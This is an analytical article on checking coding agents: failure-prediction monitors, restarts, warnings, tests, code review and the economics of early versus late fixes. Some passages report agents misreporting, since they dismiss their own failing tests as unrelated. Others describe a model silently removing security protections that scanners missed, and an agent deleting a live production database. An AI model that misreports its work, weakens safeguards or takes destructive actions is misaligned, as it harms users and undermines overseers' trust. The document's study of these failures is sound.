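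On Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B, offering the old edits raised the success rate by three to four percentage points over no intervention. It also did better than a cold restart, but the difference on each model separately could be due to chance.

Cold restarts, which began the tasks from the 194 stopped runs again from scratch, produced 81 successes, almost the same as the 80 those runs would have produced if left alone. This is the result to expect if the alarm identified tasks that the agent often fails, but gave no information about whether a particular attempt was going badly.

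### Hard tasks and bad attempts

A monitor can score well without detecting anything wrong in a run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two Django bugs that the same agent attempted ten times each. The paper's predictor assigns each attempt the failure rate of its task, using no information from the run itself.

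| Task | Successful runs | Failed runs | Risk score for every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-10914 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| django-10973 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |

Each of the 100 pairs contains one failed run and one successful run. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly and one incorrectly, and ties on the other 18, so its AUC is 0.90. But it gives the same score to all ten attempts at a given bug, so its AUC within each bug is 0.5.

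Benchmarks contain hundreds of tasks, so most of the pairs of runs compared in the usual AUC come from different tasks. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.9% of the pairs came from different tasks or different agent models. On runs by three Llama 3 models, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task reached an AUC of 0.945.

To find out what information a monitor gets from the run itself, researchers have to compare attempts by the same agent at the same task. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 147,002 recorded runs by agents using Qwen3-Coder 480B, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5 in two scaffolds, OpenHands and SWE-agent. The researchers tried to predict each run's result after the first 20,000 tokens of its record, when nearly all the runs were still going.

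Simple counts of the agent's actions separated successful from failed attempts at the same task with an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.50. A version of Wang and colleagues' small model, trained on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task, also averaged 0.50. Both results were about chance, even though agents in the largest collection had already run a test in 88% of the runs and edited code in 33%.

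In the same collection, the signal's AUC rose slowly, to 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still going. Even after the runs had ended, measuring how much of the correct fix the agent had touched gave an AUC of only 0.62.

Srinivasan and colleagues then replayed the runs with a limit on total tokens. If the scaffold stops a run at 20,000 tokens under a limit of 75,000, the replacement run has 55,000 left and must explore the project again. With Qwen3.5-122B in SWE-agent, letting every run continue solved 28.7% of tasks within the limit. Restarting the half with the worst scores solved 20.7% and used slightly more tokens.

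Continuing was better than a cold restart in 216 of 224 combinations of agents, token limits and stopping rules. Seven of the others were ties, and in the last, restarting was better by less than 0.01 percentage points. This count is less decisive than it sounds, because half of the combinations stopped runs at random for comparison, and half had limits of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens, which left a restarted run almost no chance of finishing. At the two higher limits, however, continuing was still better in 111 of the 112 combinations.

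The researchers measured the length of the record but not the cost of rereading it at every step. A restart lowers that cost by clearing the history. If every step adds 1,000 tokens and repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, a 75-step run costs about 45% more to read than a 20-step run followed by a 55-step run. Some of the restarts that used slightly more tokens in the replay might therefore have cost less money, though they would still have solved fewer tasks within the limit.

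Scores helped in choosing which runs to restart, even though they could not separate good attempts from bad ones. With Qwen3.5-122B in SWE-agent, restarting the runs with the worst scores raised the share of tasks solved by two percentage points compared with restarting the same number at random. Nearly all of this gain came from stopping attempts at hard tasks, which were unlikely to succeed anyway. Researchers who compare a monitor only with random stopping could mistake this gain for an ability to recognise failing attempts.

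### How far the results agree

Much of the apparent disagreement between the three systems comes from what happens after the alarm. Abandoning a run can save money if the monitor recognises a hard task, because the agent would probably have failed on any attempt. A cold restart helps only if the next attempt is more likely to succeed than the current one. Otherwise, it just throws away work.

StopLoss's results fit this account. Its test had one run per agent on each task, so its AUC of about 0.6 compares only runs on different tasks. It could save money on Pro even if it cannot tell a bad attempt at a task from a good one. Wang and colleagues' cold restarts also fit, since they gained only one task out of 500 with Qwen3.6-27B. Offering the new agent the old edits gained 26 because it could keep useful work. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test offering old edits, and their replacements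 had only the steps left under the limit, while Wang and colleagues' new agent had a full allowance.

It is still unclear how much FailFast contributed to the gain of 26. A fresh agent that checks another agent's edits might also improve runs that no monitor has flagged. Running the same procedure on randomly chosen runs would separate the benefit of the alarm from that of the fresh agent's check.

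The results do not rule out a useful signal that separates failing from successful attempts at the same task. The strongest results against prediction come from early in the run, whereas FailFast waits for 20 steps and can raise an alarm much later. Removing the recent steps from FailFast's input lowered its detection rate at the 5% setting from 30.5% to 22.8%, while removing the task description lowered it only to 26.3%. FailFast clearly uses the agent's behaviour, but that behaviour may partly reflect how hard the task is. With Qwen3.5-9B, cold restarts at the 10% setting raised the success rate by 2.6 percentage points, so alarms may be more informative about individual attempts when the agent is weaker.

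Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same tendency. On the Llama 3 runs, the AUC within a task rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after 20. On runs by Qwen3-Coder 480B, it stayed at about 0.50. The two studies are not fully independent, because they share an author and the same 67,074 Qwen3-Coder runs. Zhao and colleagues' live test, in which a general model missed most locked-in runs, is consistent with these results.

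Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that, under a fixed token budget, stopping runs early solves more tasks only if the monitor's AUC within a task reaches about 0.84 to 0.93. Early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Choosing which tasks to spend tokens on, based on each task's chance of success and average token use, was more effective. Their replay took the averages for token use from finished runs, which a developer with a new list of bugs would not have.

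If a monitor mainly detects hard tasks, a developer might do better to screen for them before the agent has used any tokens. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that reached an AUC of 0.84 on SWE-bench Verified using only features of the tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues used simpler features of the bug report and reached an AUC of only 0.57 on Qwen3-Coder's runs. Adding the first 20,000 tokens of the run raised this to 0.61, so starting a task can reveal a little more about its difficulty, but only after the agent has used those tokens.

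### Warning the agent and carrying on

A warning seems safer than a restart because the agent keeps its work. It can still do harm if a good run changes direction in response. Suppose that a share p of runs would fail, and that warnings rescue a share h of those and break a share k of the good ones. The success rate rises only if p·h > (1 − p)·k, or

p > k/(h + k).

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, use this condition to decide whether to intervene at all. It becomes harder to meet as agents improve. If an agent fails on a third of its tasks, warnings have to rescue failing runs at more than twice the rate at which they break runs that would have succeeded, and at more than nine times the rate if it fails on a tenth.

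Vasudev and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict failure in question answering and general assistant tasks. The model had an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the scaffold either added a warning that the run would probably fail or undid the agent's last action and let it try again. The table gives success rates on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require the agent to combine facts from several documents.

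| Agent | No intervention | Warning | Undo last action | Undo, with perfect alarms | Better of two full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 50% | 55% | 65% | 68% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70% | 67% | 69% | 75% | 77% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 37% | 38% | 68% | 75% |

Neither response improved on leaving the agent alone, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost more than 25 percentage points. The last two columns are upper limits. Even if the scaffold had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, it would have rescued fewer of them than a second attempt would have solved. Benefiting from a second attempt requires another full run and a reliable way to pick the better result.

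Most of the damage seems to come from interrupting the agent at all. On Qwen-3-8B, undoing actions at random, as often as the monitor did, gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% for the monitor in that test. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps. Often the agent already had the right answer but abandoned it after the alarm and began an unnecessary search. A coding agent rarely has a finished fix that early, so this problem may be smaller in coding.

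The AUC of 0.94 may also be inflated. The researchers measured it on 1,372 samples from only 21 tasks, so the model could have scored well partly by recognising which tasks were hard.

Interventions helped when the agent nearly always failed. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the tasks in a 50-task pilot. Interventions rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed and derailed about 56% of those that would have succeeded, so intervening would raise the success rate only if more than 82% of runs failed without it. In the full test of 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

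More detailed feedback does not always help. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the general warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 50% to 54%, still below the 57% it achieved without feedback, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 37% to 25%.

Wang and colleagues found a similar split on coding tasks when they reproduced SWE-PRM, a method from *When Agents go Astray* (Gandhi et al., 2025). In SWE-PRM, a stronger model, here Claude Sonnet 4, looks for known types of error during the run and adds advice to the agent's context. The method helped the weakest agent and seemed to hurt the strongest.

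| Agent | Success rate alone | With SWE-PRM | Failures fixed | Successes broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 52.4% | 63 | 42 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.2% | 63.0% | 40 | 36 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 63.4% | 24 | 40 |

None of these changes was statistically significant at the 5% level, although the first and last came close. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description because its code was not public, so the original might perform differently. They suggest that the advice helps strong agents little and disrupts their reasoning. The advice cost 12 to 15 cents per task, about twice the cost of an entire GPT-5.6 Luna run in Liang and colleagues' study.

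The last two columns do not show how many results the advice changed, because an agent that attempts the same tasks twice without advice will also solve some it failed before and fail some it solved. The same problem affects the pilot that Vasudev and colleagues recommend, in which a developer runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention. Repeating the runs without the intervention would show how much of the difference is chance.

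A pilot of that size is also too small for a strong agent. If the agent fails on one task in ten, 50 tasks will include only about five failures, too few to measure how often a warning turns a failure into a success.

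## Tests, code review and other checks after the run

After the agent stops, the whole change is available, so people and programs can test, read and use it rather than predict how the run will turn out. Some faults only become visible at this point.

Suppose an agent speeds up an online shop by rewriting the function that looks up a customer's address. The old function returned an empty value if the customer had no address, but the new one stops with an error. The agent updates the checkout page to match, and its tests for that page pass. Later checks could still find several problems.

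- The full test suite fails because the code that prints invoices still expects the empty value. Each file looks fine by itself.
- A security scanner reports that the new function puts text typed by customers straight into a database query, which an attacker could exploit.
- A reviewer points out that the project already has a fast lookup function, so developers would now have to maintain two. The project may also be about to replace the checkout page.
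- After release, the shop slows down at busy times because the new function opens a separate database connection for every visitor.

These checks differ in how much delay and work they add.

| Check | Typical delay | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Full test suite | Minutes, but over 20 in one of Khatri's projects | Little until a test fails |
| Security scan | Usually minutes | About ten minutes per alarm at Tencent |
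| Human review | Hours or days | Reviewer's time on every change |
| Staged release | Often days | Someone has to watch for problems |

In a staged release, the developer gives the change to a small share of users first, then to everyone if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the shop has 100,000 visits a day and a bug affects one visit in 1,000. If 1% of visits use the new version for a day, the expected number of failures is one, with a 37% chance of seeing none. At 5% of visits, that chance falls below 1%. Releasing to everyone at once would cause about 100 failures a day.

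### Tests that reject correct changes

A test suite gives a clear pass or fail on a finished change, but that result can be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

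In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that nobody had requested. The original fix for one SymPy task solved three problems, but the description mentioned only one, so agents often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other flaws.

According to OpenAI's summary, all 82 tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, but OpenAI's detailed account also counts flaws in the task descriptions. The sample also included only tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tests make a task look hard, so a sample chosen this way should contain many tasks with faulty tests. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, about 16% of the whole benchmark would be flawed.

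METR found much less of this problem. Maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the benchmark's tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected change in only one task. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The two studies also measured different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for flaws that could make a correct solution fail, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular failed change was good. METR's method can therefore miss bad tests when the agent's change is also bad.

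Tests can also pass for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests required an `edit_only` setting that the description didn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced this setting around version 4.1, so it had probably learned about the change in training. This is mostly a problem for benchmarks, since a model won't have seen the fix for a new bug.

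A test that is too narrow or too wide can lead an agent to change correct code. Before asking for another attempt, a developer can check whether the request mentions the behaviour the test requires.

### Changes that pass the tests but should not be merged

A change can pass every test and still not be good enough to merge. In METR's study, four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 265 AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, without being told who or what had written them. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

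About half of these changes would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the acceptance rate for human-written changes, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the automated test scores, compared with 35 points below without the adjustment.

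The maintainers rejected some changes because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was verbose or did not follow the project's standards. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

The real gap could be larger or smaller. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents, but the agents could not revise their work after feedback as a human developer would. METR suggests better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so current models may do better.

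### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in public projects, 71% of which were merged. They then examined 600 rejected pull requests, of which 562 were still available. The table adds the earliest check that might have prevented each rejection, which is inferred from the reasons for rejection and is not a result of the study.

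| Main reason | Pull requests | Earliest useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gave it a meaningful review | 228 | Before the run, ask whether the maintainers want the change |
| Another pull request did the same work | 142 | Before the run, search existing pull requests |
| The build or tests failed | 99 | When the agent claims to be finished, run the project's tests |
| The code was wrong or incomplete | 34 | When the agent claims to be finished, compare the code with a list of requirements |
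| The project did not want the feature | 24 | Before the run, ask the maintainers |
| It contained only setup or a trial | 13 | Often none, since some were never meant for merging |
| The agent ignored a reviewer, or there was a licence problem | 13 | During review |
| The description or branch was wrong | 9 | Before submission, check both |

Duplicates and failed tests account for 43% of these rejections. Searching for existing pull requests takes a minute, so it could be one of the most useful checks for the time it takes, but it would not prevent every duplicate. A maintainer closed one pull request because a later one combined several changes, and a search before the run could not have found the later one.

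Running the tests earlier would also miss some failures, because the project's servers may be set up differently from the developer's computer. Even so, each additional failed check on a pull request was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge.

Agents' pull requests are often rejected for reasons that have little to do with code quality. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests that people had commented on. Only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

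A merged pull request may also have needed human work. Peralta and colleagues found that 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests had needed a reviewer's feedback or corrections. Reviewers mostly dealt with missing tests, build settings and project conventions. A script could check many of these before a person sees the change.

Deterministic checks can also catch oversized pull requests early. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found that every pull request in its sample that reviewers rejected for being too large came from an agent. A scaffold can count changed lines as the agent works and tell it to split the task when the count passes a limit.

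### Security flaws from repeated revision

Developers often ask an agent to revise the same code several times, and each revision can introduce a security flaw. Shukla, Joshi and Syed tested this in June 2025 with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025). They began with ten programs in C and Java that scanning tools and experts had judged secure. The model revised each program ten times in a row, with no human review in between.

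Programs averaged 2.1 flaws after the first revision and 6.2 over the last three rounds. The researchers repeated the experiment with four kinds of request.

| Request | Distinct flaws | Critical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make the code faster | 124 | 37 |
| Make the code "better" | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

One program checked that it never wrote outside its own area of memory. When the researchers asked for more speed, the model removed that check in the first round. By the tenth round, the model had written complicated memory code that could let an attacker overwrite other data.

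Some of the increase probably comes from the programs growing, since more code has more places for flaws. Shukla and colleagues found that a 10% increase in complexity went with about 14% more flaws. The experiment used only ten starting programs. It also deliberately left out human review, so the results describe a worst case.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, March 2026) found a similar pattern, also with GPT-4o. After ten revisions, 43.7% of the programs had more flaws than at the start. When the instructions explicitly asked for secure code, the figure was still 28.6%.

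Chen and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, which was to scan the code after every revision and reject any revision that triggered a new alarm. The share of cases with hidden damage, where the model removed or weakened a protection without setting off the scanner, rose from 12.5% without the scanner to 20.8% with it.

The paper argues that scanners look for known patterns of dangerous code, so they can miss that a protection has been removed. This explains why the scanner missed the damage but not why the damage became more common. The increase may be chance, since the percentages would fit a test with as few as 48 cases per method, where the difference would be four cases. The model that judged the hidden damage may also have made mistakes.

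A better method was to list the protective code before each revision. Chen and colleagues' system works as follows:

1. It finds functions that protect the program, such as those whose names begin with `validate_` or `sanitize_`, and those that stand between a user's input and a sensitive operation.
2. The model writes a revision.
3. The system rejects the revision if it removes a protected element, fails a test, triggers a new scanner alarm or changes too many lines.
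4. It records the reason for the rejection and gives it to the model for the next attempt.

This reduced hidden damage to 2.1%. The list takes some work to build and maintain, because a legitimate redesign may need to move or replace a protected function.

Both experiments used a model that developers have since replaced, so the rates may be much lower now. But newer models still add flaws in other ways. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found that every agent wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. Security fell by an average of 3.4% compared with writing the same program on its own.

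The researchers also asked the agents to review their own flawed code for bugs. On average, the agents found the flaw they had introduced in 69.9% of cases. Such a review takes little effort and is worth doing, but it would leave about three flaws in ten for a scanner or a person to find.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

Human reviewers can find problems that tests and scanners miss, but they have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He, Agarwal and colleagues, measures the pressure on reviewers in a study of 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

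By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company's total was 3.1 times as high, partly because more developers were contributing. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

Reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment.

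Thorough review remained slow. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with written comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026.

Visible faults did not rise suddenly despite the lighter review. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes also fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within a week. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier.

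These figures do not show that quality stayed the same. Lenient reviewers will merge more bad changes, and developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem. Reversals per developer rose by about 1.4 times, though the number of pull requests rose faster. He and colleagues had no data on incidents or on how easy the code was to maintain, and they do not rule out problems that their data missed.

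Other projects also review some AI-written code lightly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active people may account for most of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people and AI together closed without an explicit review.

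The evidence on merge speed is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones on average, but AI-written changes at He and colleagues' company took longer. The company study compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The findings may differ because agents in open-source projects get smaller, better-defined tasks, which are easier to review.

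### Merging first and correcting later

If agents write changes faster than people can review them, a queue forms. Suppose agents produce 20 changes a day and reviewers can handle eight. After ten working days, 120 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait 15 days for review. By then, other changes may conflict with it. A team could instead merge each change after a few automatic checks and repair whatever breaks.

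OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that works this way. Starting in August 2025, three engineers, later seven, used Codex to build a software product without writing any code by hand. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI and some outside testers used it.

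The team allows few checks to block a merge, and human review is optional. If a test fails only some of the time, the team often runs it again later rather than delay the change. Lopopolo reasons that with so many changes, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive."

Suppose reviewing a change takes 15 minutes of a $60-an-hour developer's time and the delay costs another $5, for a total of $20. If 5% of changes are faulty and the review catches 60% of those, it finds three faults in every 100 changes, at about $667 each. By the cost formula, ignoring false alarms, the review is worth having only if fixing a fault after the merge costs at least $667 more than fixing it before.

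For an internal tool, a developer might undo the change in ten minutes and let the agent try again, so skipping the review saves money. But if the fault could expose customers' accounts, $667 is worth paying.

The OpenAI team has few merge gates but many automatic checks. Other agents review each change, and Codex revises it until they approve it. Codex can also start a separate copy of the product for each change and test it in a browser. Custom linters enforce the project's design rules, and their error messages explain how to fix the problem. Automatic checks before the merge now do much of the work that human reviewers used to do.

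At first, the engineers also spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up poor code. They later wrote down the rules they had been applying and set up regular Codex tasks to find violations and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute.

Lopopolo works for the company that sells Codex, and the post gives no fault rates or comparison with a team that reviewed everything. The team doesn't know how well the design will hold up over several years. Lopopolo warns that the approach would be irresponsible where agents produce few changes, and that other projects should not expect the same results without similar investment.

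Merging first depends on several conditions.

Small pull requests make faults easier to find and undo. If something breaks after a team has merged 16 changes since the last working version, the team can find the change responsible in four tests by testing the version halfway through and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. But this only identifies a pull request. A developer can quickly find the fault in a 20-line pull request, or undo the whole thing with little loss, but both are much harder with 2,000 lines. At He and colleagues' company, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 as AI use increased, which makes later correction more difficult.

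**Fast rollback** requires the team to notice the fault and return to the earlier version before much harm is done. Automatic alarms and staged release help. Delay can make the fault harder to remove, because new code may soon depend on the faulty change and agents may copy it into other files. Lopopolo reports that Codex repeats existing patterns even when they are poor, and newer models also tend to copy insecure code.

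**Low harm from an escaped fault.** Rolling back the code does not always undo its effects. For example, restoring the limit of five wrong passwords won't help customers whose accounts an attacker has already broken into. OpenAI's product was an internal beta, so most of its faults probably affected colleagues who expected some problems.

Few companies meet these conditions everywhere, but many meet them in part of their code. A script can easily sort changes by the files they touch. It can require human review for any change to logins, payments or stored data, and let a small correction to a help page merge after the tests pass. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go without human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read.

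## The argument for checking early, premise by premise

OpenAI's team merges first because it expects corrections to be cheap. Software engineers have more often taken the opposite view, that a mistake becomes more expensive the longer it stays in the code. Applied to coding agents, the argument for early checks has four premises:

1. The errors that make runs fail start early.
2. Errors cost more to repair later.
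3. Early checks can detect them.
4. Early checks do little harm to runs that would have succeeded.

The conclusion that developers should put their checks early in the run depends on all four premises. For example, if an error leaves no sign at step 5, a check there won't find it, however much damage the error does later.

### Errors start early

There is good evidence that decisive errors come early. Both Zhao and colleagues and Shen and colleagues found that the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through a failed run. But at that point in a live run, nobody knows whether an error will be decisive, and in most successful runs the agent also recovers from at least one error. So a check that finds an early error may not have found a failing run.

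An early error does the most harm when the agent keeps building on it. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop features over several stages, measured how often this happens. In 94.9% of stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. A blind review agreed with this label in 56 of 60 sampled stages. The agent noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

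Stages failed the hidden tests 45% of the time even when the agent's own checks covered every requirement. In 62% of these failures, an earlier stage had already failed without the agent noticing. The earlier failures may not have caused all of the later ones, since a hard project can produce a new failure at every stage.

### Errors cost more to repair later

Barry Boehm, a software engineer, reported this premise in 1976: mistakes cost more to fix the longer they remain. His 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* included a curve of these costs, based on large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. On large projects, the cost of a fix rose about 100-fold before customers received the software. The curve for small projects was much flatter.

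The usual explanation is that people build on mistakes. One wrong sentence in the requirements can lead to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation, and someone has to change them all.

Later estimates varied. The highest ratio that McConnell (2001) had seen in print came from Boehm and Philip Papaccio in 1988. They reported that a mistake in the requirements could cost 50 to 200 times as much to correct once the software was in use. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times as expensive as one during requirements and design. They added "often" because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was closer to 5. Good design could also reduce the ratio on large systems by confining most fixes to small modules.

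The evidence behind these ratios is thin. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. It identified only nine sources based on real projects, and the original data were generally unavailable. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine sets of figures as study results, but only one came from real project data and four were fictitious examples. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) reports a similar criticism from Laurent Bossavit, who considers the evidence for Boehm's curve too weak to count as research.

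Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, medical devices and web applications. The median project had six people and lasted 61 days. Developers recorded when each defect entered the project, when they removed it and how long they worked. The table shows the median minutes per defect.

| Where the mistake began | First review of that work | Integration test | System test |
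|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

None of these increases is close to 100-fold, and the researchers' statistical tests did not distinguish any of them from chance or a trivially small difference. The only increase that passed the tests was for mistakes made in planning, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing.

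The study is strong evidence against a huge, universal increase in the difficulty of late fixes, but it does not show that delay has no effect. Menzies and colleagues tested whether late fixes were "very much" harder, which they defined as requiring more effort than all the earlier phases combined. A smaller increase could still matter to a developer. The slowest tenth of requirements mistakes took at least 42 minutes to fix in the first review and at least 126 in system testing.

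The projects were also unusually disciplined. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method with planning, personal reviews and group inspections that was developed at the institute that employed two of the researchers. These habits may keep late repairs easy. The researchers also had no data from after delivery, when Boehm and Papaccio reported their highest ratios, and they did not separate serious defects from minor ones.

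The studies on both sides of the debate also compare different defects, since nobody fixes the same defect both early and late. The defects that survive until system testing may be harder to fix than average, which would exaggerate the effect of delay, or they may be minor ones that nobody hurried to fix.

ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* reports that, in one project with 7,000 defects, the time to fix a defect rose moderately, roughly with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery. By that rule, a mistake found four phases later takes twice as long to fix as one found one phase later.

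### What carries over to coding agents

Boehm's explanation depends on people having to redo a lot of work, but an agent can redo its own work for very little money. In Liang and colleagues' study, even starting again from scratch with GPT-5.6 Luna would have cost less than seven cents. Until the change leaves the run, a repair costs at most about as much as another attempt, provided that attempt succeeds.

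Late repairs can also be easy for agents. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), Codex wrote programs to play the video game Seaquest, scale an online service, and complete tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The researchers changed the conditions so that finished programs failed, then called Codex back without telling it what had changed. Codex repaired 161 of the 169 failures that its programs' own checks had missed, so the main obstacle was noticing the failures. The real success rate may be lower, because the researchers excluded changes under which no program could complete the task.

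The growing context does make later repairs more expensive. Suppose every step adds 1,000 tokens and a repair takes five steps. An agent that starts the repair after step 7 reads 50,000 tokens, while one that starts after step 27 reads 150,000. If cached text is billed at a tenth of the normal price, as in *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), the reading costs about twice as much for the late repair, which is still a small expense if the repair itself costs a few cents.

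An error that nobody notices adds even less to the computing bill. For the nine agents that *FeatureArc* ran in Claude Code, the median number of tool calls was 4% to 18% higher after a failed stage than after a successful one. The agents mostly carried on without attempting repairs.

Some errors can't be repaired. McConnell says two American space missions failed in 1999, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, because of software errors that nobody could correct once the software was in use. Coding agents can also do irreversible damage. One deleted PocketOS's live database, which was almost lost permanently.

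An irreversible action has to be checked before it happens, which may be late in the run. If an agent tries to delete a database at step 90, a monitor that reads only the first five steps will probably miss it, but a permission check at step 90 can stop it.

The same is true of a merge. Before the merge, a mistake affects one run, and the agent can try again. Afterwards, other people and agents may build on the mistake, and customers may lose data because of it, so Boehm's explanation applies again. The damage from an agent's error probably rises in a few large jumps, at irreversible actions, merges and releases, and only slightly at each ordinary step. A check just before one of these jumps can prevent most of the damage, even if it comes at the end of the run.

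### Early checks can detect the errors

Early checks are good at detecting some mistakes. A compiler, for example, can report a broken edit immediately. *Trellis* (2026) points out that an agent may otherwise not discover the error until several steps later, and may then use a lot of compute on a small fix. In its tests of open-weight models, 40% to 60% of successful repairs needed changes only within the edit that had caused the error. A scaffold that compiled the code right after each edit could have the model correct many of these mistakes before moving on. The other repairs needed changes elsewhere, so an immediate check is not enough to resolve every error.

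Predicting whether a whole run will fail is much harder. The best evidence in favour comes from Liang and colleagues, whose small trained models had an AUC of about 0.64 at their first check, step 5, on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. The same models scored 0.49 and 0.45 before training, so training improved their predictions.

When Srinivasan and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, early prediction was no better than chance, so the predictors may have learned only which tasks are hard. Knowing that a task is hard doesn't help the agent work out what to repair.

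*Done, But Still Working* (2026) calculated that stopping every run at the best moment, with perfect hindsight, would cut the cost of running Qwen3.6-27B in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold by 75%. About half of that saving (36 percentage points) would come from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeed, and the rest from stopping successful runs as soon as the code is correct. Both require information that the agent doesn't have during the run.

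Developers also can't rely on agents to write the right checks in advance, because a check written before a failure has to anticipate the form it will take. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, some of Codex's programs included checks meant to raise an alarm when something went wrong. In Seaquest, 48% of those programs' failures were ones that the checks missed and Codex later repaired. The share was 64% in service scaling and 89% in AppWorld.

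The agent also has to act on the errors it sees. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended with the agent's own tests failing. In 321 of them, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. A simple rule against accepting a finished stage while a test is failing would catch all 367, although some of the explanations may have been right.

### Early checks do little harm to good runs

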